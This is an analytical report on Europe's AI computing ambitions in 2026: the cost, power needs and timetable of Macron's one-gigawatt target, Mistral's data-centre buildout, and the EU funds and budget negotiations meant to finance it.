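A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. In practice, chips sit idle during maintenance and between jobs. If they ran 80 per cent of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300 chips.

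This is a large amount for public research. JUPITER, the supercomputer Germany opened at Jülich in 2025, has about 24,000 AI chips, so EFAI would have the equivalent of nearly half of it year-round. In 2024 Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. EFAI could do roughly three such runs a year, although the leading models of 2026 take far more computing to train. A research laboratory would also spend most of its hours on smaller experiments.

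The allocation is small by the Commission's standards for AI data centres. Each planned gigafactory should hold around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the AI factories Europe was already building, according to EOC's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, a Cypriot copy of the Commission's announcement. EFAI's average of 11,400 chips is about a ninth of a gigafactory's total and less than half of an AI factory's.

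The total also leaves out where the chips are. Training one large model requires thousands of chips in the same place, with very fast connections between them, because they constantly exchange results. If EFAI receives its hours in small portions on supercomputers in seven countries, it can run many separate experiments but not one large training run. Researchers would also have to adapt their software to move between LUMI, in Finland, which uses AMD chips, and JUPITER, which uses Nvidia's. Getting 25 million hours on one large machine over three months would be more useful for training a large model than getting the same number spread across Europe.

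The seven countries' promise to EFAI does not necessarily add any computing capacity. Unless they buy more machines, EFAI's hours will come at the expense of the climate scientists, physicists and other AI researchers who already use public supercomputers. New machines would count towards Macron's one-gigawatt target, but would meet only about 2 per cent of it, since 11,400 chips draw about 17 to 23 megawatts at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling.

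## What would one gigawatt of computing by the end of 2028 take?

One gigawatt of AI data centres would hold about 300,000 to 400,000 of the chips that Mistral is now installing and use up to 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At 2026 prices, it would cost roughly €31 billion to €49 billion to build, so Macron's figure of €50 billion is realistic. His deadline of the end of 2028 is harder to meet, mainly because of the wait for grid connections.

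### Who the gigawatt is for

Macron wanted Europe to have the gigawatt of computing, but according to Njeh, he justified it by how it would help one company, Mistral. Qué!'s *Macron señala a Mistral IA como la baza europea* (2026) also treats Mistral as the European champion in his plan. But Macron wanted part of the capacity reserved for European users in general, so Mistral is very unlikely to be the only customer.

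He cannot have meant every AI data centre on European soil either, because France alone has larger projects. In June he appeared with the head of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to present sites at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain in northern France. According to the transcript on LaFibre.info (2026), three gigawatts were already secured for these sites, and the ambition was to reach five. If those sites counted and opened on time, one gigawatt would be a very low target.

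Macron most likely meant capacity under European control, with Mistral as the main operator. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), published in August, describes a plan to build up to one gigawatt by 2030. Macron's target would require the same capacity two years earlier, although Njeh does not report whether he had this plan in mind.

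The two press accounts also differ on the deadline. Qué! gives "before 2028", a year earlier than Njeh's end of 2028. Njeh's date is more plausible, since Mistral aims for only 200 megawatts by the end of 2027.

### Chips and electricity

A chip uses less than half of the power a data centre has to supply for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and storage. It then multiplies by 1.14 for the switches and other equipment that connect the servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak load. Multiplied together, these factors come to 2.44.

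Nvidia rates its GB300 chip, the model Mistral is buying, at up to 1,400 watts. Using Epoch AI's factors, each chip needs about 3.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would supply about 293,000. This result is approximate because Epoch AI worked out its factors for the slightly older GB200. Chips in Europe's existing public supercomputers need far less power, but they also do far less work.

Operators often quote only the power of the computing equipment, known as IT power, and leave out cooling. A gigawatt of IT power would supply about 410,000 GB300s, and the whole site would draw 1.4 gigawatts at peak. Njeh's report does not specify which measure Macron used, and the choice changes the total by more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's internal analysis for a proposed five-gigawatt site was based on two million chips, or 400,000 per gigawatt, according to Data Center Dynamics. On either measure, Macron's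 target equals three or four of the EU's planned gigafactories at their minimum size.

A real site would use less than 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, because chips are sometimes idle and cooling needs less power on cool days. Epoch AI models a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average and that cooling and losses add 14 per cent to the equipment's electricity use over the year. That gives 7.1 terawatt-hours.

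France can generate this much electricity. It consumes about 450 terawatt-hours a year, so even the full 8.76 terawatt-hours would add only 2 per cent, and it has recently exported around ten times as much as that. The price matters more than the supply. At the American industrial price in Epoch AI's model, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 7.1 terawatt-hours would cost about $590 million a year. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That would raise the annual bill to between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion.

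French nuclear power could keep it towards the lower end, but others want that power too. Stan (2026) reports in *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that Mistral argues France should reserve its cheap nuclear electricity for European firms rather than sell it to American technology giants. Mistral would gain from such a rule, but a large foreign data centre can take up grid capacity that a European one needs, even when the country as a whole has electricity to spare.

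### What it would cost

Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt range from about $32 billion to $60 billion. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion late in 2025, while Nvidia gave a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* puts the Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. For data centres with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the manufacturer Foxconn expects more than $47 billion per gigawatt and a yearly power bill of about $1.3 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million*.

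Much of the spread comes from the chips. Nvidia sells them in racks, cabinets of 72 connected chips that work as one large computer. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a GB300 rack costs about $4 million and a Rubin rack $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Bernstein puts the Rubin rack at $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300 chips, or $4.3 million for every 72, which supports Morgan Stanley's estimate for that rack.

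The building and its power and cooling systems cost about $11.3 million per megawatt of IT power in 2026, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt, according to Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*. This figure comes from an investment newsletter and may be low. Bernstein's numbers imply nearly $15 billion per gigawatt for the same items, which would add about €3 billion to each total below.

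A gigawatt of IT power would run 410,000 GB300 chips, which would fill about 5,700 racks and cost $23 billion. The building and its systems would add $11.3 billion, bringing the total to $34 billion, very close to Bernstein's estimate. Rubin chips draw more power, so fewer can run on a gigawatt. If Foxconn's $47 billion includes the same $11.3 billion, nearly $36 billion remains for equipment, enough for about 4,600 racks at Morgan Stanley's price. The table converts these sums into euros and adds three years of electricity at Foxconn's rate, because a site opening at the end of 2028 would operate for about three years of Macron's five-year period.

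| Chips and price per rack | Computing equipment | Building, power and cooling systems | Cost to build | With three years of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 at $4 million | €21 billion | €10 billion | €31 billion | €35 billion |
| Rubin at $7.8 million | €33 billion | €10 billion | €43 billion | €47 billion |
| Rubin at $9.1 million | €38 billion | €10 billion | €49 billion | €52 billion |

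The Rubin rows are the better guide because a developer ordering in 2027 would probably buy Rubin or its successor. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that Nvidia planned to ship the first Rubin systems in the third quarter of 2026 and large volumes from the fourth. At Rubin prices, €50 billion would pay for the gigawatt and its first years of electricity, with little or nothing left over. Every extra million dollars per rack adds about €4 billion to the total. If Macron meant one gigawatt for the whole site, including cooling, the cost to build falls by nearly 30 per cent, to between €22 billion and €35 billion.

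The computing that a dollar buys has increased by 37 per cent a year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so a gigawatt of newer chips can cost more and still be better value. A government rushing to meet a target set in gigawatts could do so with older, cheaper chips that provide less computing.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power with GB200 chips costs an American hyperscaler, one of the very large cloud companies, a total of $8.5 billion a year. Most of this is the cost of equipment and buildings spread over their useful lives, and the rest includes power, maintenance and staff. The operator would have to earn about €7.8 billion a year from customers to cover it. The annual cost would rise to about $13 billion if the chips stayed useful for only three years, and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven.

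### Five years of money for a two-year job

Nearly all the construction money has to be available by the end of 2028. If Macron's €50 billion were paid out evenly over the five years to November 2031, only about €21 billion would have arrived by the end of 2028. That is €10 billion less than the cheapest case in the table requires and €28 billion less than the most expensive. Most of the gap would open in 2027 and 2028, when developers have to pay for the chips.

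The longer, five-year period is more likely to reflect debt than replacement chips. A developer can borrow to buy chips and repay the loan from what customers pay for computing time, so five years could be the length of the financing. Chips installed in 2028 would usually stay in service beyond 2031, so the €50 billion would not have to cover a second set.

Mistral has already done this on a small scale. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that seven banks lent the company $830 million to buy 13,800 chips. Six of them were the French public investment bank Bpifrance and private banks including BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and HSBC, and the seventh was the Japanese bank MUFG. Mistral would need about 30 such loans to finance 410,000 chips.

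Banks will want evidence that customers will come, and Mistral has already signed some up. Buyers of its "European Compute Units" commit now and get access to computing power once Mistral has built it. The first five are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that they are committed for around five years with no early exit. The buyers therefore share the risk that Mistral will build late.

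These orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look because ASML is also a large shareholder in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts may have policy reasons to buy, as Stanciuc points out. Mistral has not published the value of the commitments, so it is unclear how much of the €7.8 billion a year they would cover.

Microsoft could contribute more. In July it signed a deal worth several billion dollars to use part of the computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal makes the project easier to finance but leaves less capacity for Europeans, a conflict that Macron's proposed reservation would have to settle. Mistral also raised €3 billion from investors in September. That would pay for 6 to 10 per cent of the gigawatt, though Mistral can borrow a larger sum against it.

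### The wait for power

A developer has to find a site, obtain permits, connect to the grid, put up the building and install the chips. Some of this can happen at the same time, but the chips cannot run without power. From mid-November 2026, Europe had 25 months to do it all.

France began preparing sites early. At the AI summit in February 2025, it announced a faster procedure for connecting a small number of suitable sites to the grid. The first contract under this procedure came almost a year later, in January 2026, for Campus IA at Fouju, south-east of Paris. The campus belongs to Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor.

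Even this accelerated contract does not promise a gigawatt by Macron's date. RTE (2026), the operator of the French transmission grid, promised 240 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would power about 70,000 GB300 chips and their cooling, and a second step of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. The site could eventually draw 1,400 megawatts. Unless RTE delivers the second step a year early, the most advanced large project involving Mistral will have about a quarter of a gigawatt at the end of 2028.

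The rest would have to come from other sites, and developing a new one involves long waits. *צרפת רוצה להפוך למעצמת AI*, in the Israeli daily Maariv, lists slow grid connections, lengthy permits and local opposition as the main obstacles to France's AI plans. Governments can shorten permit procedures by law, but landowners and neighbours can still go to court over a new high-voltage line. New sites may be quicker to develop in countries with spare grid connections, such as Sweden, where Mistral is also building.

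Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. *Dwarkesh Podcast's Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost and argues that developers could sensibly pay twice as much for it to open sooner. This makes sense when billions of euros' worth of chips would otherwise sit idle. In France, though, using gas would give up the advantage of low-carbon nuclear power, and the turbines also need permits.

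Construction itself can go fast. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Building that fast takes many electricians and other skilled workers. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 people on site, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. Campus IA has a slower schedule. Its partners expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and open by 2028, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025).

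An earlier plan for a gigawatt in France shows the risk of relying on a single developer. In February 2025 Fluidstack, then a London-based cloud company, signed a memorandum with the French government for one gigawatt, with the first 250 megawatts due by the end of 2026, insideHPC's *'Plug, Baby, Plug'* (2025) reported. By March 2026 Fluidstack had decided to concentrate on the United States, Laurent writes, citing Bloomberg. The site it had planned to use, at Bosquel, is now one of SoftBank's, but France lost more than a year.

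### Memory and American chips

A shortage of chips could still delay a site that has power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In 2026, AI developers wanted more than these companies could produce. Zafar describes memory as a second constraint on supply, alongside the specialised packaging that joins it to the processor.

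Memory prices rose accordingly. Memory of all kinds makes up 26 per cent of the cost of a Rubin rack, up from 9 per cent for the previous generation, according to Mujtaba. Bernstein thinks the newest high-bandwidth memory could cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. The 20,736 gigabytes in a GB300 rack cost $317,000 by Digital Citizen's figures, and the same quantity at $53 would cost $1.1 million. Across 4,600 racks, the difference is about €3.3 billion. A European buyer who waited would save money if the shortage eased before 2028, but might miss the deadline.

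A customer of Mistral's size also has little influence over which orders suppliers fill first. Nvidia and the memory makers have far larger customers in the United States, several of which order for more than one gigawatt at a time. A joint European order would give buyers more influence, if governments and companies could agree on one in time. Nvidia is a shareholder in Campus IA, which may help that project.

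This leaves Mistral dependent on Nvidia, an American chip designer. Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* lists only Nvidia chips (the GB200, GB300 and B300). TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the United States can restrict their export. It could stop Europe from expanding or replacing its computing capacity, though chips already running in France would be much harder to switch off than a model on an American company's servers. In the Rubin cases, about three-quarters of the construction cost would be for computing equipment, most of which comes from outside Europe.

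### How far Mistral has to go

Mistral's largest known site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, where the French company Eclairion built the data centre. The 13,800 GB300 chips were to bring its IT power to 44 megawatts. At Epoch AI's ratios, those chips account for about 34 megawatts, so the site probably holds other equipment too. NVIDIA still described the data centre as under construction around June 2026. The Associated Press wrote at the end of July 2026 that Mistral was running one of the largest AI data centres in the EU. Both can be true if Mistral is filling the site in stages.

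Forty-four megawatts is 4.4 per cent of a gigawatt. According to Techzine, Mistral is building a campus in Sweden at an expected cost of $1.2 billion and aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. To reach Macron's gigawatt on its own, Mistral would have to expand its computing capacity fivefold in 2028, an increase for which its own plan allows up to three years.

Mistral has moved fast before. It approved its cloud business in April 2025, received its first GB200 racks in July and took on its first outside customers in March 2026. But it was installing racks in a data centre that another company had built, which is much easier than adding 800 megawatts in a year. Even if Mistral meets its 2027 target of 200 megawatts, adding the first 240 megawatts at Fouju would bring the total to only 440 megawatts, or less if the two overlap.

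A few hundred megawatts by the end of 2028 is therefore more realistic, with the full gigawatt around 2030. Macron could speed this up by pressing RTE to bring forward the second connection at Fouju, which would help him meet his deadline more than another billion euros would.

### The largest sites abroad

In the United States, companies are building single sites of a gigawatt or more. New Carlisle, at 1.1 gigawatts, was the largest site that Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026. Quartz reported that month that five sites of at least one gigawatt, each with a different operator, should come online in 2026. Together they would have at least five times the power that Macron wants for Europe, two years before his deadline.

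Macron's gigawatt could also be spread over several countries. That would suit Mistral's customers, because a model needs only a small number of chips to answer a question, and a data centre near the user can respond slightly faster. But five sites of 200 megawatts cannot easily train one very large model together, so Mistral would lack a machine to match New Carlisle even if Europe met the target.

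The comparison will probably look worse by 2028. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the record would be about 12 times as high at Macron's deadline as when he set it. Limits on power and money may slow growth, but even at half that pace the record would more than triple from its November 2026 level.

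Some French specialists think a serious attempt to compete would need far more than €50 billion. In *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (2026), Tristan Claret-Trentelivres, Raphaël Doan and two co-authors propose that France raise €620 billion over three years, mostly from private investors, to develop its own frontier models. At €43 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 14 gigawatts if all of it went on data centres. France would struggle to raise that sum, about a fifth of its annual output, and to connect enough sites to the grid in three years. One gigawatt would let Mistral train good models and serve many European customers, but not rival the largest American developers in computing power.

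## Through which European funds and programmes would the money flow?

Macron's €50 billion for computing has no fund of its own. The money would have to come through several European instruments, some of which buy shares in companies and leave it to them to build data centres. Of the two funds he mentioned in November, only the scale-up fund can already invest. Most of the other EU money depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034. National leaders failed to agree on that budget on 27 November, five days before the Tech Creators summit.

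The table shows where the instruments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who decides | Form of the money | Private money expected per public euro | Legal stage | Earliest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleup Europe Fund | Commission, pension funds, banks, foundations | EQT, a private fund manager | Shares | Up to €4 | In force since August 2026 | 2026 |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) | EU programmes, states, European Investment Bank, private investors | Still open | Shares | €6 | Proposal without a budget | By 2028, if the plan holds |
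| AI gigafactories | EU, states, private investors | Commission and participating states | Share of building costs, in return for computing time | €2 | Call for bids since July 2026 | After contracts with the winners |
| AI IPCEI | National budgets and companies | Each state, with the Commission's approval | Mainly grants | No fixed ratio | Aid needs the Commission's approval | Probably 2028 |
| European Competitiveness Fund | EU budget | Commission, under rules set by governments and Parliament | Grants, loans, guarantees, shares | Varies | Under negotiation | 2028 |

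### The scale-up fund

The public-private fund that Macron described as already in place is almost certainly the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission completed the last legal steps on 4 August 2026, according to its *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). The fund has a target of €5 billion. Its founding investors include the German insurer Allianz, the Danish group Novo Holdings, the Dutch pension fund ABP and the investment company of Sweden's Wallenberg family. The Commission is contributing €1 billion, according to the Scottish Rural Network. Some of the other €4 billion is also public money, because one of the founding investors, EIFO, belongs to the Danish state.

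The Commission's contribution comes from Horizon Europe, the research programme in the current EU budget. This is why the fund could start in 2026 while other plans have to wait for the next budget.

EQT, a Swedish private equity firm, chooses the fund's investments independently and on market terms. The fund is part of the European Innovation Council's investment arm, but its manager is entirely privately owned. This arrangement has a legal advantage, since a public investment on the same terms as a private one normally does not count as state aid. It also means that neither Macron nor the Commission can tell EQT to buy shares in Mistral.

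The fund is somewhat late and smaller than the Commission had hoped. The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025) gave spring 2026 as the date of the first investments, but in August 2026 the Commission still expected them "in the coming weeks". The Commission also wanted the fund to reach €25 billion eventually, according to PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups*, but in August the fund was still raising money for the first €5 billion.

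Even at full size, the fund can do little for large data centres. It can invest up to €300 million in one company, about 1 per cent of the lowest cost estimate for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Sixteen investments of that size would use up nearly all its money, and the fund also has to serve biotechnology, quantum computing and clean technology. The fund could help Mistral indirectly by giving it more capital to borrow against.

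A second programme for growing companies, the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative (ETCI 2.0), has a much larger headline figure. The European Investment Bank Group and other investors hope to use it to mobilise up to €80 billion with the backing of all 27 EU governments, according to the European Investment Fund, which is part of the group. The programme itself aims to raise up to €15 billion, the Dutch technology site IO+ reported. It invests in large private funds, which then buy shares in companies, so the EU has even less influence over whether the money reaches a data centre.

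### STEF and the other €50 billion

STEF is meant for investments too large for the existing funds. According to HedgeCo Insights' *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), the European Innovation Council invests up to €30 million in a company and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, and a Commission official said that "larger tickets" (larger investments in a single company) were missing for strategic companies.

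The Commission also wants to use these stakes to keep companies in Europe (Kitson, 2026, *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*). Its ability to do so would depend on the size of each stake and the rights that come with it. At the price ASML paid for its shares in Mistral in 2025, €1 billion would have bought less than 9 per cent of the company. A shareholder of that size cannot normally stop a sale or a move to the United States unless it negotiates a veto.

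The €50 billion figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. On 25 November she called it a "target scale" and a "sufficient starting point", according to *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026), published by the trade site Industry Contents. The Commission's proposal for a Quantum Act, presented the same day, refers to STEF but allocates no fixed budget to it. The €50 billion is an official aim, but no law yet supports it, and governments and Parliament still have to negotiate the act.

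HedgeCo Insights reports that Macron supports this figure. It is separate from the €50 billion he wants for computing, which would pay for data centres. STEF would buy shares in companies, and Hürriyet Daily News lists AI, semiconductors and space connectivity as possible fields. Nobody has said how long STEF would take to invest its money. The two sums could overlap if STEF bought shares in Mistral and Mistral spent the proceeds on chips.

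STEF's size depends heavily on private investors. The Commission hopes they will put in six euros for every public euro, which by Gupta's arithmetic makes the public share about €7 billion. If they put in only two, the ratio the Commission hopes for in the gigafactories, the same public money would produce a fund of about €21 billion.

Investors will also want to know who would choose the companies. If the fund can make only profitable investments, it may miss strategically important companies, but letting ministers choose will put off private investors. The Commission and governments have to settle this before STEF can start, which is currently planned to happen by 2028.

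### The call for seven gigafactories

The gigafactory programme comes closest to what Macron wants, because it pays for data centres directly. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. About €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026, The Next Web).

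The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European states jointly buy supercomputers, is responsible for the programme. Under rules that EU governments approved in early 2026, the EU can pay up to 17 per cent of a gigafactory's capital cost, and the participating states must contribute at least as much. The two contributions together come to about a third of the cost, in line with €10 billion out of €30 billion. In return, the EU and the participating states receive computing time that they can give to researchers and young companies.

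Stan counts only about €1 billion of the €30 billion as committed. The €20 billion in private money was only hoped for when the call opened, since nobody had yet won a contract. The committed public figure is most likely low because the EU can commit money only from an existing budget, and the current one ends in December 2027 with most of its funds already assigned. National governments also have little reason to ask their parliaments for money before they know whether a site in their country has won. Most of the €10 billion in public money therefore depends on decisions that have not yet been made.

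The timetable makes this harder. The Commission wants the gigafactories to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), but the next EU budget starts just six months earlier. The winners would have to order chips and start building in 2027 with their own or borrowed money, while much of the public share was still uncertain. A large company may accept that risk, but a smaller one would pay more for its loans or wait.

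The €30 billion total also looks too small for seven sites. At the prices used earlier for Macron's gigawatt, the minimum of 100,000 GB300 chips per site would cost about €5.1 billion, and the building, power and cooling another €2.5 billion. Seven such sites would cost almost €54 billion, so €30 billion would pay for about four, or two or three with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The Commission can choose fewer sites, since it asked for "up to" seven, or let private investors cover more of the cost.

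Four sites would still be enough for the call alone to meet Macron's gigawatt target, if the winners built on time and he counted their sites toward it.

### The AI project of 19 states

An Important Project of Common European Interest, or IPCEI, needs no European fund because each government uses its own budget to pay the companies it has selected. State-aid rules make an exception for these joint projects, which serve Europe as a whole. The Commission checks that the aid covers only the shortfall that would make a project unprofitable, and that companies elsewhere in Europe benefit from the results.

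Nineteen states are involved in an IPCEI for AI, which the German technology site Heise put at more than €10 billion in September 2026. For an earlier IPCEI on microelectronics, the Commission approved up to €8.1 billion of state aid from 14 states in June 2023 and expected €13.7 billion of private investment to follow. If the €10 billion for AI is all state aid, it is more than the aid approved for microelectronics. If it also includes private investment in the same proportion, the state aid is less than €4 billion.

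Approval of the microelectronics project took about a year and a half from the states' first submission. At that pace, counting from September 2026, the AI project would receive its first money in spring 2028. Governments can sometimes let companies start earlier, at the companies' own risk.

An IPCEI usually supports research and the first industrial use of a new technology. New cloud software or a European chip design could qualify, but standard servers full of Nvidia chips are a poor fit. Even with 19 states taking part, most of the aid is likely to go to companies in the larger or richer ones.

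### AI in the 2028–2034 budget

The Commission has proposed an EU budget of nearly €2 trillion over seven years, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). Much of the AI money would come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which would combine 14 existing instruments under four headings. The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for the fund, and the European Parliament's industry committee voted in November to raise this to €264.35 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026).

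The Commission's original plan set aside roughly €50 billion for digital technology, which AI would share with other fields, including chips, quantum computing and telecommunications networks. That is about €7 billion a year for all of them combined, and it is unrelated to either of the other €50 billion figures. Horizon Europe would add money for research.

Two sets of decisions determine what funding AI receives. The budget's size and main divisions need unanimity among governments, so any one government can block them. The European Parliament must then consent by an absolute majority of its members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. The rules of each programme, such as what the Competitiveness Fund may pay for, also need Parliament's approval but only a qualified majority of governments, so a government that wants to block them usually needs allies.

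António Costa, who chairs the European Council, presented a budget compromise on 21 November, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). EUalive's *Costa trims EU budget proposal by 10% to woo frugal states* (2026) reports that he cut the Commission's plan by €204 billion, or 10 per cent, to about €1.78 trillion. Competitiveness would still receive 120 per cent more than in the current budget, and Horizon Europe 57 per cent more, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). But compared with the Commission's plan, Costa makes some of his larger cuts to competitiveness and defence, and largely spares direct payments to farmers. If the Competitiveness Fund lost only the average 10 per cent, it would have about €23 billion less.

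Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden pay more into the EU budget than they receive, and are among the countries that want a smaller one. This is awkward for Jetten, who co-hosted a summit on faster AI investment days after his government had resisted a larger budget. A smaller budget could still contain more money for AI if governments spent less on farming and poorer regions. Germany and Sweden want to shift money towards defence and security, while Spain and Italy pushed for more agricultural and regional funding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Neither group treats AI as its first priority.

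The leaders gave up after more than 12 hours of talks and will try again on 17 and 18 December. Macron said that France would not accept more cuts, and that he could not conclude a deal after 31 December because the presidential election would be too near, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). His deadline puts pressure on the others, but weakens him if they believe he needs an agreement more than they do. Jetten and Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni said they were not bound by the deadline.

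Any budget the governments agree on would also need Parliament's consent. Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's two budget negotiators, called Costa's proposal unacceptable. Parliament could refuse, though it has usually settled for limited increases.

If the budget is late, the spending limits for 2027 remain in force, so the EU would still have money. But many programmes expire at the end of that year, and governments and Parliament would have to extend them. New instruments such as the Competitiveness Fund would have to wait.

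### New revenue and joint borrowing

Costa's proposal would also raise money from outside national treasuries through a 3 per cent levy on certain digital revenues of large technology companies. The levy could bring in €5 billion a year, ABC News reports. American companies would pay much of it, but the revenue would go into the general budget and would not be reserved for European alternatives. Ireland, where many of these companies have their European headquarters, strongly opposes the levy.

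The EU could also borrow, as it did after the pandemic, when governments agreed on a joint package of about €850 billion. The next budget has to start paying down that debt. In 2020, Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden resisted borrowing to finance grants, and Germany accepted it as an exception. These five countries are still the main opponents of doing this again, while Macron has long supported more joint borrowing. New borrowing would need the agreement of every government and usually ratification by national parliaments.

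Long-term borrowing suits a data centre's power lines and buildings better than its chips. Power lines and buildings can last for decades, so it is reasonable to repay their cost over decades, but AI chips may be useful for only about five years. If the EU financed chips with 30-year bonds, taxpayers would still be paying for them long after operators had scrapped them.

### From the budget to a data centre

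Suppose the leaders reach a deal, and one euro from a national budget goes towards a gigafactory. Its route would look roughly like this:

1. The national treasury pays the euro to the EU. Under Costa's proposal, such contributions would average 0.82 per cent of national income, compared with 0.80 per cent now.
2. The seven-year budget assigns it to the Competitiveness Fund, and the annual budget for 2028 or a later year releases it.
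3. EuroHPC signs a contract with the companies that won the bid. The euro is now a legal commitment.
4. Participating states add another euro, and private investors add about four.
5. EuroHPC pays the companies part of the money in advance and the rest as they complete agreed stages of the work.
6. The companies spend the six euros. At the prices used above, more than four of them go on computing equipment, and the rest pays for the building, power and cooling.

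The first two stages alone could take until well into 2028. In the previous budget round, leaders reached a deal in July 2020, but the main research and digital programmes got their legal basis only in spring 2021, several months after the new budget began.

Most of the equipment would come from outside Europe, so suppliers such as Nvidia would receive about twice as much as taxpayers put in. Europe would still gain a data centre under its own laws and a claim on the centre's computing time. But the public money would do little to build a European chip industry unless the contracts required European components, and European versions of the most expensive components are hardly available.

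STEF would use its money from the budget to buy shares in companies, and each company's management would decide how to spend it. Under an IPCEI, a national ministry would pay the money directly to a company.

### Why the totals do not add up

The headline figures for the Scaleup Europe Fund, STEF, the gigafactories and the AI IPCEI add up to about €95 billion. Excluding EIFO's contribution, at most €28 billion of this is public money, and that assumes the whole IPCEI figure is state aid. Only about €2 billion of public money could be identified as committed: the €1 billion that Stan counts for the gigafactories and the Commission's €1 billion for the Scaleup Europe Fund.

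Several of the announced totals also include the same money:

- The EU's contributions to STEF and to gigafactories after 2027 would come largely from the Competitiveness Fund or other EU programmes. Anyone who adds them to the EU budget counts them twice.
- Macron's €50 billion for computing and the €30 billion for gigafactories could pay for the same data centres. If Mistral won a gigafactory contract, both totals would include its costs.
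- The €200 billion of AI investment that the Commission announced in February 2025 already included €20 billion for gigafactories. The €30 billion is a newer estimate for the same programme.
- A government could use the same national subsidy to support an IPCEI project and to meet its share of a gigafactory's cost, if the rules allowed it. It would then appear in two announcements.
- ETCI 2.0 invests in funds that invest in companies. If it puts €100 million into a fund and the fund puts it into a company, the programme, the fund and the company can each announce the same €100 million.

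The largest figure, about €500 billion, is the Commission's estimate of what its wider push for tech sovereignty would require, according to HedgeCo Insights. STEF's €50 billion would contribute towards meeting that need.

Private money is especially easy to count twice because the forecasts for several programmes can include the same euro from a pension fund. High leverage can also be misleading when investors would have invested anyway. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, before STEF existed. If STEF had added €500 million to that round, the Commission could have reported six private euros for each public euro, even though the public money had attracted no private investment.

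### Can public money attract enough private money?

Gupta argues that the EU delivers when it buys an asset or guarantees a market for it, and misses its targets when it relies on private investors. The clearest success on his list is EuroHPC, which bought supercomputers with public money. He also credits the EU with a two-hundredfold increase in battery production capacity. He lists hydrogen, the Chips Act of 2022 and the AI investment plan of 2018 among the failures. He expects STEF to be created, but later and smaller than announced.

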